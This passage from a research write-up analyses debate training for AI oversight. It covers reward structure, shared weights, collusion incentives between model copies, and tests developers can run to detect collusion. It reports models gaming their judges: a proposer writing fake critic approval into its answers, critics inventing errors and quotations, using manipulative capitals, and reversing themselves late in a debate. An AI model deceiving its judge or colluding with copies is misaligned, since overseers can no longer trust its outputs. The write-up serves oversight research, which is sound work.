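If the prompt matters as much as the shared habit, κ is 1 and the critic's endorsement falls by 0.39s. The endorsement rises only if κ is below about 0.16, so the joint term determines the critic's behaviour only when the model barely distinguishes between its roles.

In Kenton and colleagues' training, the critic often conceded early on but rarely did later, which suggests that the roles separated. Other opposed roles can share weights too. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), one model plays both an attacker, which writes harmful requests, and a defender. This model's attacks stayed varied, while a model trained only to attack settled into a few patterns.

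### A separate baseline for each role

Training algorithms usually subtract a *baseline*, an estimate of the average reward, from each text's reward and reinforce the text according to the difference. When one model plays two roles with different average rewards, a single baseline is too low for one role and too high for the other. If the proposer averages 0.7 and the critic 0.3, the pooled average is 0.5, as it is in every debate where the rewards add up to 1.

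| Text | Reward | Minus pooled baseline | Minus the role's own baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weak solution | 0.6 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| A good critique | 0.4 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

With the pooled baseline, the update makes the weak solution more likely and the good critique less likely.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, introduced separate baselines for training one language model on both sides of zero-sum games such as tic-tac-toe and a tiny version of poker. They keep a running average b for each role in each game. After a game with reward R,

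b becomes αb + (1 − α)R,

and the update uses R − b. *Stratagem* (2026) gives 0.99 as a typical value of α.

Without separate baselines, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its average score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. With them, the reasoning stayed at 1,300 to 1,500 characters and the score rose from 40% to 47%.

A pooled baseline adds noise to the gradients but does not bias them, although *Stratagem* and *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) both describe them as biased. Subtracting a constant leaves the average gradient unchanged, because a text can become more likely only if others become less likely, and these effects average to zero. Liu and colleagues set out to fix this noise problem. The noise may be especially harmful to the weaker role, because most of its texts fall below the pooled baseline and so get negative values.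 *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that such values can make training unstable and damage a model's general command of language.

Separate baselines don't remove the effect of a joint term. In the endorsement example, the average push on e is still 0.01.

### What separate weights cost

Giving each debater its own weights prevents the cancellation, because the critic's gradient then changes only the critic. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the two roles may interfere with each other's learning when they share weights, but note that separate weights would double the memory required. Liu and colleagues see another advantage in sharing weights, which is that any improvement in one role gives the other a stronger opponent.

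A compromise that takes fewer computing resources is to freeze a shared base model and train a small set of extra weights, called an *adapter*, for each role. Each role's updates then change only its own adapter, so the two roles' updates can't cancel each other out.

Giving each debater its own weights doesn't change the rewards. If a joint term in the rewards makes dishonest coordination an equilibrium, two separate models can also reach it.

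### Whether copies cooperate because they are alike

Copies of a model might also cooperate because each predicts that the other will choose as it does. In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example, two players each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 4 and the other earns 0. Defecting earns a player 1 more whatever the other does. But if both players are sure to make the same choice, the only possible outcomes are 3 each and 1 each, so cooperating looks better.

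*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al., 2022) turns this into a game. Each player submits a threshold. Both then see the difference between their thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, and each cooperates if that number is no higher than its own threshold. A player earns 3 if its opponent cooperates, plus 1 if it defects itself. If both thresholds are 1, both players always cooperate and earn 3. If one player lowers its threshold to 0.9, it defects 20% of the time, but the difference also makes its opponent defect 10% of the time. It then earns 3 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 2.9 on average, so it has no reason to lower its threshold.

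They also prove that, with a suitable measure of similarity, such a signal can support an outcome as an equilibrium if and only if the outcome gives both players at least their minimax payoffs. In a debate with only the judge reward, these payoffs are v for the proposer and 1 − v for the critic. They add up to 1, the total reward, so copies have no surplus to share, and the only outcome that qualifies gives each debater exactly what it could have secured alone.

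Adding a joint term to the reward creates an incentive to collude. Suppose two copies debate flawed proofs and each takes each role half the time. As before, the judge gives the proof 0.9 if the critic stays silent and 0.2 if it objects. Both debaters also get a bonus of 0.01 when the critic stays silent. The table shows what a copy earns on average over the two roles.

| | Other copy stays silent as critic | Other copy objects as critic |
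|---|---|---|
| Stays silent as critic | 0.51 | 0.155 |
| Objects as critic | 0.855 | 0.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which silence is the cooperative choice. A copy always earns more by objecting, but two silent copies do better than two that object. Without the bonus, both pairs would earn 0.5.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, model degrees of similarity. A player that considers switching assumes that the other will switch too with probability b. Silence is stable here if

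0.51 ≥ 0.5b + 0.855(1 − b),

which requires b to be at least 0.97. With a bonus of 0.1, b only has to be 0.75. For exact copies, b is 1, and Kundu and colleagues prove that they compare only outcomes in which everyone switches together. That is the test that gave every set of weights the same score of ½. With a joint term, the score becomes ½ plus the average of f, so exact copies would choose whatever raises f the most, however small it is.

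The argument is weak in debate because it treats the model as choosing a policy before it knows its role. A critic reading a flawed proof already knows its role, and the proposer has already written its text. The critic earns 0.8 by objecting and 0.11 by staying silent. It would stay silent only if it gave weight to its copies' rewards in other debates, or stuck to a policy it would have chosen in advance.

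Ordinary training works against collusion between the two copies, because it compares different critiques of the same proof. Oesterheld and colleagues trained randomly initialised policies to respond optimally to each other, and the policies generally defected. The policies reached partial cooperation only after separate training to cooperate with copies of themselves.

Language models may already reason this way before any debate training. Kundu and colleagues gave nine models a single prisoner's dilemma and a score for their similarity to the other player. Without a score, all but the oldest model defected almost every time. With a score, six models always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and still always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini always defected, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity and not at all at 100%. The models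 were responding to a number in a prompt, and some cooperated even when told the score came from coin tosses, so the results don't show that debaters would recognise a copy and cooperate with it.

AISI's research agenda includes the open question of what independence such protocols require between models. Using models from different developers may not be enough. Kundu and colleagues compared five models from different developers on tests of values, personality and reasoning, and found similarity scores of 62% to 99%. Scores were lower only for agreement on very hard exam questions.

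## What debate training experiments show

If a critic's only reward comes from the judge, it loses reward by staying silent about a flaw it knows of, so training should make such silence rarer. But the critic can also earn reward with bad objections that the judge believes, so training could encourage those too. Experiments so far fit both predictions, with critics conceding less as training goes on and several learning to fool the judge.

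### Training with and without a critic

Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge can solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The trained model starts slightly below that level and soon passes it. The researchers compared debate with two ways of training a proposer alone, and measured accuracy on problems outside the training set.

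| Training | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Proposer alone, rewarded by the judge | 72.6% |
| Proposer and critic, rewarded by the judge | 74.7% |
| Proposer alone, rewarded for correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic raises accuracy by only two percentage points, about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows. The difference grew after the peak, because accuracy fell with further training when there was no critic but stayed close to its best level when there was one. This matters because a developer who doesn't have the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

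The comparison pools three runs without a critic and four with one, which used different word limits and prompts. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but warn that this figure is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

The proposer trained alone learned an odd trick. It wrote comments in the voice of the judge or of a critic into its own solutions, in about 90% of cases by 30% of the way through training. One problem concerns a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile. Nine letters arrive in order during the day, the secretary has typed letter 8 before lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The model answered 2⁷ = 128, one for each set of earlier letters that might still be in the pile. It then wrote a passage in which "Bob" checks every step and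 finds no flaw, and the judge accepted the answer. No critic took part in that run. (The answer is 704. If k earlier letters remain, letter 9 can fit into the sequence in k + 1 places, or the secretary may have typed it already. Adding up k + 2 over all 128 sets gives 704.)

A proposer can fake a critic's approval when there is no critic. When Kenton and colleagues trained the proposer with a real critic, which earns more when the answer fails, they no longer saw this late in training. The critic conceded less and less, and it ended up equally adversarial whether its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions or to find the strongest evidence against them. So the reward shaped its behaviour more than the prompt did. The critic also conceded less on correct solutions, which it should have accepted.

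Another of their experiments comes closer to testing collusion. They prompted the proposer to give convincing wrong answers, and the critic to defend wrong answers and attack right ones. If both follow these prompts, they argue for the same wrong answers. They also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. Early in training, critics with this prompt often missed obvious errors or accepted flawed mathematics. Yet the proposer's peak accuracy was about as high as in debates with ordinary prompts, because the proposer learned to ignore its instructions and solve the problems.

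The critic kept inventing errors in the solutions because it gains reward when the judge believes a false attack, but loses reward when it defends a wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild stress test because a prompted habit may be easier to unlearn than a trained one. In September 2026, Brown, Kirch and colleagues reported that zero-sum debaters told to hold back together agreed less on the targeted questions.

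In a post about their experiment, Kenton and colleagues write that debate training starts with models that are not yet misaligned enough to collude and trains them in a way that "locally precludes collusion". But they write that models that are already misaligned and have had no debate training could easily collude to fool the judge.

### Whether these rewards have a constant sum

The debaters' rewards from the judge always add up to 1, but two penalties can lower the total. One applies to each word over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, and the other is the −1 for an invalid format.

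The test with four match-ups shows whether the sum is still separable. Kenton and colleagues don't give the charge per extra word, so call it λ. Suppose the limit is 100 words, and that a full explanation of a flaw takes 60 words for a plain proof and 160 for a tangled one. The reward sums are then

| | Critic always keeps to 100 words | Critic explains the flaw in full |
|---|---|---|
| Plain flawed proof | 1 | 1 |
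| Tangled flawed proof | 1 | 1 − 60λ |

and the test gives 1 − 1 − 1 + (1 − 60λ) = −60λ, so the sum isn't separable.

The format penalty isn't separable either. Suppose the judge would still give the flawed proof 0.9 when the critic stays silent and 0.2 when it objects. An invalid format from the proposer then changes the two sums from 1 each to −0.9 and −0.2, so the test gives 1 + 0.9 − 1 − 0.2 = 0.7.

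The theorem about marginals therefore doesn't apply directly. However, neither penalty can raise the total above 1, so the debaters can't earn a bonus by agreeing. Penalties that good play can avoid also leave the average judge reward unchanged in any CCE. Good play can avoid the format penalty, but it can avoid the word-limit penalty only if the best critique fits within the limit. If it doesn't fit, the proposer can gain from the critic's loss, but the two still don't gain together.

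The two roles share weights, which can be dangerous when their opposing judge gradients cancel and a joint bonus is left over. Here no such bonus exists. (Kenton and colleagues used a proprietary training algorithm and list no KL penalty among the rewards, so this covers only the rewards they describe.)

Kenton and colleagues also tried debates that could end in a draw. In these preliminary runs, debate did no better than training the proposer alone, and sometimes did worse. They don't report the reward for a draw, so the debaters' rewards may not have added up to a constant. The result is a reason for caution about draws, but it isn't evidence that the debaters colluded to get them.

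### Critics that fool the judge

In early runs without word limits, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every debate. According to Kenton and colleagues, accuracy then collapsed. They think debate training does this with current models unless something restrains the critic. Even with limits, critics used bold type and capital letters and told the judge that the solution had a catastrophic flaw. Against the weakened judge, they also made up quotations from the solution. A rebuttal from the proposer made the weakened judge's verdicts more reliable, although the rebuttals soon used capitals too.

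Kenton and colleagues plan to deploy only the proposer's first answer, so they consider a lying critic acceptable as long as the proposer learns to give correct answers.

They contrast their results with a concurrent 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, who trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Llama model as the judge. The two debaters' rewards were zero-sum. Wells and colleagues capped each text at 768 tokens, which leaves the sum of the rewards constant, and they describe no length or KL penalty in the reward, which would make the sum vary.

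The proposer's accuracy rose, and with the weaker judge it rose more than it did in training without a critic. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In the version with two critic turns, the judge became much less accurate after about 50 training steps, mostly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The same attacks also misled a stronger judge, but more slowly. These results come from a single random seed, so the size of each effect is uncertain.

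In the longer debates, the critic often said in its first turn that the solution appeared correct, then called the same solution incorrect in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. This is closer to the opposite of collusion, although the first critique alone might look like collusion. With zero-sum rewards, the critic loses nothing by agreeing at first if it can take the agreement back before the verdict, and agreeing leaves the proposer with no attack to rebut.

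It may seem strange that the proposer improved while the judge got worse. But the proposer learns from differences in reward between its own solutions. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones at first, and later only 30% and 10%. The judge has become a poor guide to what is correct, yet a correct solution still earns 0.2 more than a wrong one. (The figures are invented.)

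### Earlier experiments with other rewards

Before these experiments, researchers mostly trained debaters on QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. The debaters can read the text, but the judge sees only what they write or quote. One debater has to defend the right answer and the other a wrong one. Because the answers are assigned, debaters can't learn to propose honest ones, but two of the experiments used rewards that are useful to compare.

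In 2023, Anthropic trained debaters based on Claude 2. Each debater's reward was the judge's logit for its own answer minus the logit for the other answer, plus a score that a separate preference model gave its argument. When the two rewards are added, the logit differences cancel and only the preference model's scores remain. The debaters wrote without seeing each other's arguments, so each score depended only on one debater's strategy. The sum is therefore separable, and the debaters could gain nothing by coordinating.

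Further runs without the preference score gave qualitatively similar results. Anthropic also trained the judge in parallel, using the correct answers. The judge's accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 steps, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. A judge trained this way gains nothing by colluding with a debater. Anthropic reported neither collusion nor exploitation of the judge.

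In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues compared the judge's confidence, its logit and its logarithm as rewards. The debaters were Llama models with 8 billion parameters, and the judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts. The training method was a variant of direct preference optimization, or DPO, which takes two speeches for the same side and makes the better one more likely. After one round of training, the models that learned from the logit and from the logarithm had these win rates:

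| Reward | Against the model before DPO | Against standard DPO | Against the model trained on plain confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of the confidence | 76% | 71% | 42% |
| Logarithm of the confidence | 79% | 67% | 41% |

Only the logarithm breaks the constant sum, and the shared interest in an undecided judge that it creates survives in DPO. Suppose a bold speech moves the judge's confidence to 0.9 on half of the questions and to 0.1 on the rest, while a vague speech leaves it at 0.5. In the simplest version of the method, the logarithmic reward trains the model to prefer the bold speech with probability

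0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 0.64 on half of the questions and 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.17 on the rest,

for an average of 0.40. With the plain confidence or the logit, the average is exactly 0.5. So the logarithm should tilt a debater towards vague speeches. But a win only requires confidence above 50%, and a judge at 51% counts the same as a judge at 95%. The win rates therefore can't show whether the debaters became vaguer.

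In their main runs, Arnesen and colleagues used the judge's plain confidence as the reward, so the two debaters' rewards had a constant sum. After training, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, and the debaters quoted almost twice as much of the text. Models trained to persuade the judge without an opponent quoted 70% less, and their arguments worked less well on a different judge. The debaters showed no such sign of exploiting the judge.

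Their method also keeps each debater close to a reference model. The coefficient on this constraint is 0.5, but they multiply the judge's confidence by 7, so its effective strength is 0.5/7 ≈ 0.07. If an argument raises the judge's confidence by 0.3, the odds that a debater makes it can grow by a factor of about e^4.2 ≈ 67. An argument that the reference model makes once in a thousand debates would then appear in about 6% of debates. A rare but decisive argument could therefore stay rare without collusion.

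Judges in the experiment were equally accurate after one-turn debates, where neither debater could reply to the other, and after two-turn debates. This limits what the experiment can reveal about silence. If rebuttals hardly affect the verdict, a debater loses hardly any reward by leaving them out, so the theorem gives no reason to expect it to keep making them.

### When debaters barely learn

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two separate copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model as the prover and estimator in prover-estimator debate, using claims about QuALITY texts. A stronger model decided what was true. The estimator learned to reduce the squared error of its probabilities. The prover earned reward for finding subclaims that the estimator had misjudged and for reaching correct final answers, minus a KL penalty. These rewards don't add up to a constant, since a correct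 final answer raises the prover's reward without lowering the estimator's.

Guan and Hou updated the estimator five times for each update to the prover, as the theory advises, but the estimator's accuracy stayed near 0.6 and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did little better. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims were barely related to the original claim, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it could read the text.

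Guan and Hou describe agents that exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but their measurements don't support this well. The prover's KL divergence from its starting policy stayed almost flat, so the prover had hardly changed and can't have learned to exploit the estimator or collude with it. The experiment does show that a good equilibrium is of little use if the models can't reach it.

Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) imitates debate training without changing any weights. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model judges each solution paired with each of its critiques. The payoffs are zero-sum, so the proposer picks the best of several solutions and the critic picks the most damaging of several critiques.

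Without a critic, picking solutions the judge liked raised the win rate on programming problems but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic prevented the drop in accuracy, but picking the best of ten critiques instead of a random one made no clear difference. The main tests used only 28 questions, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed.

This seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' finding that debates against a frozen critic did no better than training with no critic. The difference may come from how strongly the proposer was optimized. Picking the best of 20 solutions is mild optimization, while a long training run gives the proposer time to find whatever a fixed critic always misses. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that a better critic may help only once the proposer has learned to exploit a fixed one.

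### The missing experiment

No experiment published up to late 2026 appears to vary only a joint reward term. Arnesen and colleagues' logarithmic reward comes closest, but it also changes how debaters value risk, and they report only win rates for it. Allowing draws changes the rewards but also gives the judge a new option. Anthropic removed a single term, but it was separable, so it shouldn't have helped debaters coordinate anyway. The claim that joint bonuses lead to dishonest debates therefore rests on theory and small games.

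A clean test would need two training runs. In both, the critic gets an extra 0.05 whenever it reports no flaw. The proposer also gets 0.05 in the first run, but loses 0.05 in the second. The critic's reward rule is the same in both runs, but the two debaters' rewards have a constant sum only in the second. If the critic lets more false answers through in the first run, the shared bonus is the likely cause.

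The theory predicts different results for shared and separate weights. In the example of the division by zero in line 12, a critic that stays silent loses 0.7 in reward and gains 0.05, so a critic with its own weights should learn to object in both runs. If the debaters share weights and the model barely distinguishes between its roles, the judge gradients can cancel. In the first run, the remaining gradient then favours endorsement, while in the second the two halves of the bonus cancel too.

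### Tests for a training run

Developers can check their own runs for gains shared by both debaters. The easiest way is to add up the two rewards in every debate and log the total. Under Kenton and colleagues' rules, the total should be exactly 1 unless a debater was penalized. Any other total without a penalty points to a bug or an unintended joint term in the rewards.

If the reward includes a bonus, the developer can use the log to check how often the debaters collect it. Suppose each can earn 0.05, and the average total rises from 1.02 to 1.09 during training. That means they went from collecting the bonus in 20% of debates to 90%. This alone doesn't show dishonesty, because honest debaters may collect it too. The developer should compare the totals for right and wrong answers on questions with known answers. If the debaters earn more in total for wrong answers, they have a shared interest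 in giving them.

Another check is *cross-play*, in which saved versions of one debater play against earlier or later versions of the other. Kenton and colleagues paired proposers and critics saved 5% of the training run apart. Later proposers did better against the same critic until about 40% of the way through training, and later critics did better against the same proposer until about 25%. After those points, neither improved consistently.

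Rising win rates could also come from a cycle in which each new version beats the opponent's previous one. But accuracy was rising during the same period, which makes real improvement more likely. A continuing cycle would also have kept producing the pattern after 40%, and Kenton and colleagues saw no clear cycling.

The separability test can use numbers from the same match-ups. In this invented example, each cell shows the proposer's judge reward, then the sum of both debaters' total rewards.

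| | Critic from halfway | Final critic |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer from halfway | 0.60, 1.00 | 0.55, 1.00 |
| Final proposer | 0.58, 1.01 | 0.70, 1.08 |

The test gives 1.00 − 1.01 − 1.00 + 1.08 = 0.07, so the final pair earns a surplus that neither debater can earn with the other's older version. The judge rewards suggest that the surplus comes from the final critic conceding reward to the final proposer. The final proposer gets 0.58 against the older critic but 0.70 against the final critic, so the final critic gives up at least 0.12 in judge reward.

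If the total has a standard deviation of about 0.1 across debates, 400 debates per pairing give the result a standard error of 2 × 0.1/√400 = 0.01, small enough to detect a surplus of 0.07. Two versions from the same training run may share a habit that formed early. All four cells would then include the habit and the test would miss it, so it is worth also pairing proposers and critics from separate runs.

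The most demanding check is to freeze one debater and train the other further. Kenton and colleagues similarly trained a critic against a fixed proposer, using correct answers. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. In their main runs, then, the critic may have missed flaws more because the judge was hard to convince than because the critic lacked ability. But the experiment doesn't measure the critic's regret in the debate itself, because the rewards were different and the proposer was a standard Gemini model that had not trained in those debates.

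To measure how much reward the original critic gives up, a developer can freeze the final proposer and train a new critic against it on 1 − r alone, without length or KL penalties. The new critic should start from a model that took no part in the original training, since it might otherwise inherit a tendency to stay silent. If the proposer's average judge reward falls from 0.70 to 0.45, the original critic was giving up at least 0.25 per debate against that proposer.

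The developer then needs to check which answers account for the drop. If the judge now rejects more wrong answers, the new critic is raising objections that the old one left out. If the judge rejects more correct answers, the new critic has probably found a way to fool it, as the critics without word limits did. In that case, the old critic's lower reward is not evidence of collusion.
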